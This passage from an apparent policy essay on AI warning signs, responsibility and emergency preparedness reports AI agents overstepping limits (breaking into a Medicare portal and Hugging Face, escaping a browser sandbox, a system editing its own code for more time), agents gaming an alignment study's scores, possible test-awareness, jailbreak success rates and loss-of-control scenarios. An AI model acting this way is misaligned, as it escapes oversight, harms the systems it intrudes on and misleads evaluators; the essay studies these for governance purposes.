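Signs about conduct pose a separate problem because the early ones are usually weak. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, names this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It proposes that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. By the time the technology improves enough to make the same alarm reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

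Real warning signs of AGI have looked less dramatic than those in films. In films, a machine saying it has feelings is a turning point that sympathetic characters take seriously. When real models began to say so, they were imitating human writing, and developers trained or instructed them to stop making confident claims about having feelings. Similarly, when an experimental system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task, nobody was in danger.

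The effect depends on people confusing what a false alarm shows about the alarm with what it shows about the danger. Suppose an alarm goes off 90% of the time when there is a danger and 30% of the time when there isn't. If the chance of danger starts at 1%, the alarm raises it only to about 3%, and people are right to dismiss it. A few years later, more capable systems have raised the starting chance to 30%, and the same alarm now raises it to 56%. The early false alarms are a good reason to think the alarm unreliable, but not to think the systems are still as weak as they were.

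It is less clear how often people make this mistake. *The Lemoine Effect* offers examples but no measurements, and its claim that this happens with *all* alarms about AI is surely too strong. Grace suggests the opposite, that the first person to raise an alarm takes on the embarrassment and makes it easier for the next person to raise one. Which of them is right may depend on what happens after the first alarm. People can still raise the subject if the first person turns out to have been half right, but they may avoid it for years if everyone laughed at that person.

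The events of 2026 fit the strong version badly. *The Lemoine Effect* criticizes the world for doing nothing about the early signs, but the Australian government took it seriously when an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Years of smaller incidents had not led the government to dismiss this one, perhaps partly because the victim was a government. Google, by contrast, didn't think it needed to announce its own model's break-ins.

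A reassuring result can also make people treat a sign as dealt with. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. The 0% is good news, but a model that recognised the test could also have scored 0%, and Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Later in September, OpenAI abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, so its leaders evidently didn't treat the sign as dealt with.

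### Building an alarm

Grace advises choosing measurable signs before anyone has a reason to be embarrassed about them, and getting people with authority to agree in advance on what the signs mean and what precautions should follow. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much detail this takes. The agreement has to specify the score, the harness, who does the measuring, and what happens next. If it omits any of these, people can argue about them after the sign appears, when they have the most to gain from a particular answer.

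The company that built the model shouldn't measure it. The Next Web reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most such measurements vary by a few percentage points, and an outside expert said that late changes are routine. Even if every change was innocent, a threshold is of little use when the reported figure can change from one side of it to the other and back in an afternoon.

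People can also set private alarms. A minister or manager could write down today what would persuade them that AI had become an emergency, then check the note every few months. This takes almost no effort, and they would at least see when they had changed their criteria.

A second remedy is a survey of experts that people can cite. "The median researcher in a large survey gave about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction" is much easier to say in a meeting than "I'm frightened". The figure comes from a survey by Grace and others. However, experts' answers depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Those asked about automating every occupation said 121 years, though they had first given dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed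 their last answer later. People can quote the shorter estimate to raise an alarm or the longer one to calm others down, so a survey is most useful when it repeats the same question every year and reports the change.

Surveys of experts also do nothing about ordinary people's misreading of one another, for which a public opinion poll is the better remedy.

The third remedy is small-group discussion. Grace points out that if five hundred people in one hall were instead split into a hundred rooms of five, some groups would leave, and the rest might see them go. If each of ten rooms had a 10% chance that someone would break the silence, the chance of this happening in at least one room would be 65%. A meeting can get some of this benefit by having people talk in pairs before anyone speaks to the whole room. This fits the finding that bystanders who can talk to one another are less prone to pluralistic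 ignorance, and it is easy enough to try in a safety team or a parliamentary committee. But small groups of like-minded people can also talk themselves into too much alarm, and Grace notes that once worried people form a side, members may feel pressure to be more worried than the evidence warrants.

Agreed thresholds seem the most promising of the three for capability signs, because people lack a shared idea of what those signs mean. Small groups and polls are better suited to correcting social misreading. None of the three does much about motivated doubt, though people find it harder to reject a threshold they have already signed.

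### The costs of calling it an emergency

An alarm can mobilise people and still do harm. Hodder and Martin support their objections to emergency language with the history of the movement against nuclear weapons. In mid-1980, the campaigner Helen Caldicott told audiences that they had six months to save the world by stopping Ronald Reagan from winning the presidency in November. He won, and no nuclear war followed. Her methods drew many people into the movement and put others off. Millions marched in 1982. Less than ten years later, most peace organisations had shrunk to a few core campaigners, although the remaining weapons could still kill tens of millions of people.

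Hodder and Martin think that a movement built on crisis burns out. But the end of the Cold War explains at least as well why people stopped marching against nuclear weapons, so this one case can't settle the question. Their warning about deadlines is sounder. A campaigner who predicts a date for AGI and gets it wrong gives people a reason to ignore the next warning, much as Lemoine may have done.

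Critics also complain that emergency language can silence disagreement among people on the same side. When people believe there is no time left, anyone with a slower plan seems disloyal. That would be a loss for the debate about AI, where worried people disagree about nearly everything else.

Peace activists who spoke only of the end of civilisation also had no plans for a small nuclear war. Hodder and Martin compare them to a fire brigade that warns everyone about fires but never prepares to fight one. Someone who talks about AI only as a cause of human extinction may likewise have little to say when an agent breaks into a health insurer's website and harms nobody.

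## Who takes the emergency as theirs to deal with?

People who agree there is an emergency can still expect someone else to deal with it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. Five weeks later, a group of state legislators asked the companies to agree on a pace among themselves. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that left each company in charge of its own safety. This pattern looks like diffusion of responsibility, but it can have other causes.

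### Diffusion, dispute and refusal

Besides diffusion of responsibility, inaction can come from a dispute over who has the authority, or from a refusal to act by a body that clearly has it. The best way to tell these three causes apart is to see what gets people to act.

| Reason for inaction | Typical evidence | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Everyone agrees that somebody should act, and expects it to be someone else | Naming one of them, or telling them that nobody else will act |
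| Disputed authority | Several bodies claim the job, or they point to legal limits on what they may do | A law or court ruling that settles who decides |
| Refusal | A body has used its power before and gives reasons for not using it now | Better reasons, political pressure, or a new person in charge |

The US government can hardly excuse inaction by claiming that it has no power over model releases, because it has used that power before. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks in the summer, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. The government's power over models that a company trains but does not release is less clear.

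According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, some incoming committee leaders in the US House lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions. This is nearly the opposite of diffusion of responsibility, since they all want responsibility for AI, but it could delay a law just as long.

Companies are also unsure what they may legally do together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A company that asks the government to organise a slowdown may be handing off the work, or it may be avoiding coordination that a court could find illegal. One way to find out would be to give companies a clear antitrust exemption and see whether they then agreed on anything.

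### Who asked whom

The main public appeals differ in whom they expect to act.

| Appeal | Who made it | Who is supposed to act | What they are supposed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Over 50,000 signatories | Nobody in particular | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | The US government | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI |
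| Joint statement, 3 September 2026 | State legislators | The leading AI companies | Agree on a pace that outsiders can verify |
| Letter to the Senate, 16 September 2026 | Advocacy groups | Congress | Let the government set binding safety standards |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Each company | Monitor its models and have the monitoring audited |

The 2025 statement, which the Center for AI Safety described in its newsletter, did not specify who should impose the ban. Leaving this out may have made the statement easier to sign, because people could support a ban without agreeing on who would enforce it, but it also meant that the statement made no one responsible for acting.

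"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but didn't name anyone to lead that effort. They also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes this as a request to prepare for future coordination.

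The signatories turned to Washington because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, most of them were doing what a bystander does by phoning the fire brigade, since an engineer can't negotiate with China. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes another letter, in which nearly a thousand employees instead urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. A company can do that by itself, so it makes sense that these employees asked their employers rather than the government.

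This defence works less well for signatories who run companies. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Leaders like these can inspect and restrict their own models without waiting for a treaty, and to some extent they did. About two weeks after the letter, Anthropic let METR's evaluators in, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its model training after the attack on Hugging Face. So the companies took some responsibility for their own models while asking the government to deal with the race between them.

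In a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous. They may have had good reasons to withhold their names, but nobody can ask them to do more.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of laws in New York, Illinois and California urged the companies to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework at once. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, whereas the employees had said companies couldn't slow down without government help. Both may be right, and if companies and governments then wait for each other, nothing happens. But the legislators' appeal is a poor example of diffusion, because they had already passed laws and said they didn't see the framework as a replacement for government action.

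Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups took the clearest position. They wrote to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory standards, and that independent audits should be compulsory.

### The White House's answer

The Trump administration had considered the question of responsibility several times before the accord. Fortune (2026) reports that in May, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else. On 2 June he signed a version under which companies may submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release. According to PPC Land (2026), it closely resembles President Biden's mandatory scheme, which Trump had revoked on returning to office. In August, the White House kept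 its framework for evaluating models private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the most important technology in the world can't have "secret, voluntary rules".

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, after rejecting guardrails on AI earlier that month. The accord says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised to monitor its models and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that monitoring. The team and the auditor are to report to an independent committee of the company's board. The companies will also meet to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or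 a single testing method.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said the same day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

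Trump's refusal to regulate doesn't fit diffusion of responsibility well, because he had the power to restrict models, had used it in the summer, and gave a reason for not wanting to do more. The case for his approach is that the companies know their own systems best and a voluntary accord can start sooner than a law. The accord also states plainly who is responsible, which neither the 2025 statement nor "Pacing the Frontier" does. But the companies set the standards and hire the auditors, so a company that gives itself an easy test faces few consequences.

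The administration's language soon became stricter. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force agreed to commission a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules.

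The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but nobody has announced a penalty for missing one.

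### Contractors, colleagues and the agents themselves

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Meta was among the companies that had disclosed incidents in testing before they signed the accord. One of Meta's models had intruded into another company, and Meta attributed the intrusion to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. Meta may well be right about the cause, but that doesn't settle who should have prevented it. A developer chooses its contractors, supplies the model, and can ask to check the test environment before the test begins.

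If a developer relies on the contractor to seal off the test, and the contractor relies on the developer's model to stay within its instructions, both might fail to check that the seal works. If each assumed that the other was checking, responsibility would have diffused between just two parties. The contract and the emails from before the test would show whether this happened or whether one side was given the job of checking and failed to do it.

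Something similar can happen among engineers. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, whose systems combine software modules that many people work on in turn. The engineers often didn't see the questions in guidelines on responsible AI as theirs to answer, or within their power to answer. They considered some of this work a job for the person before or after them in the chain. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before the incidents of 2026 and dealt with harms in general. The engineers may also have been right, because someone who writes one module may not know what product it will end up in.

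Staff can also see themselves as the last resort. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking up. They had already taken responsibility, and the obstacle they described belongs to a later step of the model.

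*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) describes three excuses that the philosopher Iris Marion Young said people make when many people contribute to a harm: they didn't know enough, they were working for someone else, or competition left them powerless. People in AI can make all three excuses, and "Pacing the Frontier" relies on the one about competition. An excuse can be true, though. Two companies under real pressure may each be unable to slow down alone, and telling them to feel more responsible wouldn't change that.

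People can also blame the AI system itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as several AI "civilizations". Critics replied that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for its agents and its lax security, according to Fortune (2026). Buddeberg reports that most philosophers in the field don't think AI systems can bear responsibility, because they lack prerequisites such as freedom and the ability to act on reasons. If these philosophers are right, blaming only the agent leaves nobody responsible.

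### What the public expects

Americans seem to want their government to take charge. In an AP-NORC poll reported by CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was important for the US government to keep AI under human control. These answers don't show how people would divide responsibility between the government and the companies, since people can want the government to act and still hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents do.

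Voters who want the government to act can also act themselves. In an exit poll for November's midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Many voters were probably thinking about electricity bills and local building sites, so this is only weak evidence of a response to warning signs of AGI.

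### Is a handful of companies different from a crowd?

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and everybody knows who they are. This should make diffusion less likely. Each neighbour in Queens could imagine that another had already phoned the police, but Google can see whether OpenAI has published its safety tests. People who know each other also seem to help more. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy* cites an experiment by Latané and Darley in which 70% of pairs of friends helped, against 40% of pairs of strangers. (Whether the heads of rival AI companies are more like friends or strangers is another matter.)

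The effect of numbers can be worked out in a simple model, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *N* companies would each gain *b* if somebody did a useful job, such as developing a shared safety test. Doing it costs *c*, which is less than *b*. A company that does the job gets *b* − *c* for certain, while a company that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too. Let *q* be the chance that any one company waits. Acting and waiting are equally attractive when

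*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹)

which means that *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that everybody waits is *q*ᴺ.

| Number of companies | Chance that nobody acts if the cost is 10% of the benefit | Chance that nobody acts if the cost is 50% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% |

Having five companies instead of a thousand helps a little, but reducing what a company loses by volunteering helps much more. The model assumes that the companies are identical and that one volunteer is enough, so it doesn't apply to a slowdown, which may fail if a single company refuses to join.

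A company that won't slow down unless its rivals do thinks that slowing down alone would be useless or ruinous. This is a coordination failure, and it needs an agreement that binds every company. It isn't diffusion of responsibility, because the company isn't relying on its rivals to slow down in its place. Diffusion seems a better explanation for neglected jobs that any one company could do for all of them, and for gaps between a developer and its contractors.

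### Naming someone

The usual remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to single somebody out. In *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky repeats the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to point at one bystander and ask that person for help. A commenter adds that Cialdini tried this after a car accident by pointing at individual drivers, and they responded at once. He couldn't know what they would have done if he hadn't singled them out. Markey's study of chat groups compared requests that named someone with requests that didn't, but naming someone only brought a reply 14 seconds sooner, and the request took almost no effort to answer.

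The volunteer's dilemma suggests why naming who should act might work. If everyone expects one particular company to do the job, that company knows the others will wait and the job won't get done unless it acts. It will act if it stands to gain more than it loses. But naming won't move a body that has decided it would lose too much, which is how Trump seemed to regard strict rules. Such a body also has to be required to act.

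Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce obligations on developers of general-purpose models. It can require information from them, evaluate their models, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos in June, before these powers began, so it can sometimes get access without them, but the powers matter when a company refuses.

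Illinois law requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. A legal duty to be audited is better than a promise, because a developer can't drop it when money is tight. But auditors only report the faults they find, so someone else still has to be responsible for fixing them, and for stopping the model if the developer doesn't.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and demanded records of safety incidents and safeguards. On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands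 come much closer than the accord to pointing at one bystander, because a named company has to answer. But consumer protection law may be a poor fit for an internal model that no consumer has used.

The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm from resulting hacks. That would make it harder to blame a contractor, though lawyers could argue over whether the developer or the contractor gave the instructions. Ferguson's role at the commission may conflict with his role as one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as seemingly more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

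By December, many American bodies were working on part of the problem. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department had announced its own task force in November, partly to keep its investigations from interfering with each other. Members of the House had formed a caucus to look into the causes of AI incidents, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Having several investigators is better than having one if any of them can uncover a danger, but worse if each assumes that another has the power to stop it.

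Buddeberg discusses a broader idea from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility for making sure that tasks "are assigned". On this view, someone with no power over AI can still press for somebody to be given the job. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did roughly that. But people can easily leave a shared duty to others, so it works best as a step towards naming a particular body to do the job.

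The accord gives its most specific assignment to the board committee. The companies agreed that it would oversee the auditors' reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A few named directors could find it hard to claim later that they thought someone else was dealing with a problem. Their ability to do the job depends on powers that the accord doesn't specify, above all the power to stop a release that the chief executive wants.

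## Does anyone know what would help?

A director on one of the new board committees might read an auditor's report about a dangerous model, accept that the committee has to deal with it, and still not know what to do. This step is easier in a street emergency, because even untrained people can do a lot with a quick phone call, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implementing Action* (2016) points out. The director has no equivalent emergency service to call about AI, and the well-informed people the director could ask give opposite advice.

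### Four kinds of advice

Supporters of a halt argue that nobody has shown how to control a system far more capable than people, and that a mistake could be impossible to undo. They conclude that developers should stop before they build one, as the 2025 superintelligence statement demanded. But a halt would work only if every capable developer stopped and stayed stopped, which would take governments willing to inspect developers and enforce the halt. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

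Others would settle for a slower pace, so that safeguards and laws can catch up. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it paused training for two weeks in the summer and engineers used the time to isolate training systems and extend monitoring. A pause to install network controls can end once they work, but there is no obvious point at which to end a pause "until AI is safe".

A third group wants a careful developer or country to stay ahead and spend its lead on safety. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its normal speed while its rival carries on as before. The lead then lasts

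*L* / (1 − *f*)

months. A six-month lead lasts a year at half speed, or six months at a full stop. The plan fails if making the system safe takes longer than that, or if the leader never feels far enough ahead to slow down. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes, thinks America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

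The remaining option is to strengthen defences by fixing weak software and giving power and water systems secure backups. A country can do this without anyone else's agreement. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and defences that stop today's systems may not stop later ones.

Much of this disagreement comes from different views on how long it would take to learn to control very capable AI and whether rivals would keep an agreement. A six-month lead has little value to someone who thinks learning control will take decades, and people who expect China to cheat see little point in a treaty. But people on all sides could want to know when an agent has escaped, be able to shut it down, and warn whoever it might harm, so work on these doesn't have to wait until the larger disagreement is settled.

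### What "Critical" triggered

A safety framework is a developer's attempt to decide in advance what it will do. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer has to apply certain safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such frameworks and traces the idea to METR itself, in 2023.

OpenAI designated a model as Critical in cybersecurity for the first time in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

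- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it.

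OpenAI acted before it was certain that a model had reached its Critical level of cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out. The Critical level required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitoring that can automatically stop a model's unauthorized actions. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation and judged the safeguards sufficient, and two days later it began the release.

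Here the Critical level led to better safeguards and delayed the release by some weeks, though its name might suggest that it would stop a release altogether. That is still a real response, and few others in this field have specified so clearly who acts, on what evidence, and what follows. The main weakness is that OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

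Astra's own refusals are also only a partial barrier. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. If an attacker made five independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI relies on further layers, such as abuse classifiers, to catch attempts that get past the model.

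*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes two useful variations. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers have to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass it, so that the authorities can plan. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on development or release. OpenAI has since asked Congress to pass national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Depending on how Congress wrote them, developers might no longer make the final judgement.

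### Plans for losing control

Developers set thresholds to prevent an emergency, but Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that very little work covers what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. The paper proposes a framework for containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing institutions and infrastructure to withstand it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control. Without such distinctions, a plan would prompt the same response to a brief escape as to a spreading one.

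Nobody has settled when such a plan should start. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public.

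*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this subject that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Each time, different players took the parts of the president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through computer systems around the world, with no known motive.

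The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, and some were incompatible, so they needed a fast way to identify the attacker. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI agent had already spread so widely. They also wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

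This is fairly direct evidence of a failure at the fourth step. The players knew about the attack, could see that it was an emergency, and had the job of responding. But it was only a game, and the government may have secret plans the players didn't know about. A lack of warning can't explain the gap, because *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had examined federal readiness for loss of control a year earlier.

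China has more written plans. Zhang and colleagues report that its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. A standards committee then issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity, and instructions for every phase from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, and say current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

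Diplomats could also draft a treaty in advance to save time in a crisis, but the draft would give nobody any power until governments agreed to it. Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggests that international organisations prepare protocols they could use without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

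### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident.

The channel's usefulness will depend on what the definition covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Australia's, a call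 would be required under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. A hotline is of little use if the official responsible for it learns about an American incident from a newspaper. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

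In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the direct US-China channel on AI as something the two countries were still creating, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). In Shenzhen later that month, Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

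| Prepared response | Who acts | Trigger | Powers | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework | OpenAI | Its own tests of a model's capability | Delay, restrict or withhold its own models | Used in earnest for Astra |
| China's guidelines | Companies that provide generative AI | An incident, graded by severity | Control of their own services | Unclear |
| American response to an escaped AI | The president and security advisers | Not agreed | Those of the federal government, though players doubted it had the means | Four RAND games, with no plan to follow |
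| Institutes' plans for loss of control | Whoever adopts them | Proposed, not agreed | None of their own | None as official plans |
| A treaty drafted in advance | Governments that join | Whatever they agree | Whatever they agree | Not possible yet |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Not yet defined in public | Notify each other | Still under construction in November |

### What researchers know how to fix

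It is better to build a model that behaves well than to rely on a plan to shut it down when it misbehaves. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested whether AI agents could do some of the research needed to build such a model. The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model departs from what people intend, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

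Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in a small open model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the score to choose what to try next, for up to 48 hours. On a test where a perfect score is 1, the share of the problem that a method solved was

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. The mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't score well by excelling at a single test.

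The best methods reduced all ten failures, and worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures that the researchers had tackled. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

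In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the fully trained version that Anthropic released. This is the more encouraging result for AGI, because developers would need a current model to help align a stronger successor.

These methods reduce failures without removing them. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The methods also need a test to improve against, and no test exists for a failure nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days. If each attempt needed a three-day run, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days to make 150 attempts. The case of OpenAI's agents leaving each other tips on a German wiki looks much more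 like one of these slow-to-appear failures than like a wrong answer in a quiz.

Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the study's reported results came from cheating, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. Automated research on these questions could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then wrongly believe they had solved the problem. For now, developers know a good deal about fixing faults they can name and measure, but much less about fixing other faults.

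### Arguing for safety before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before they train a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

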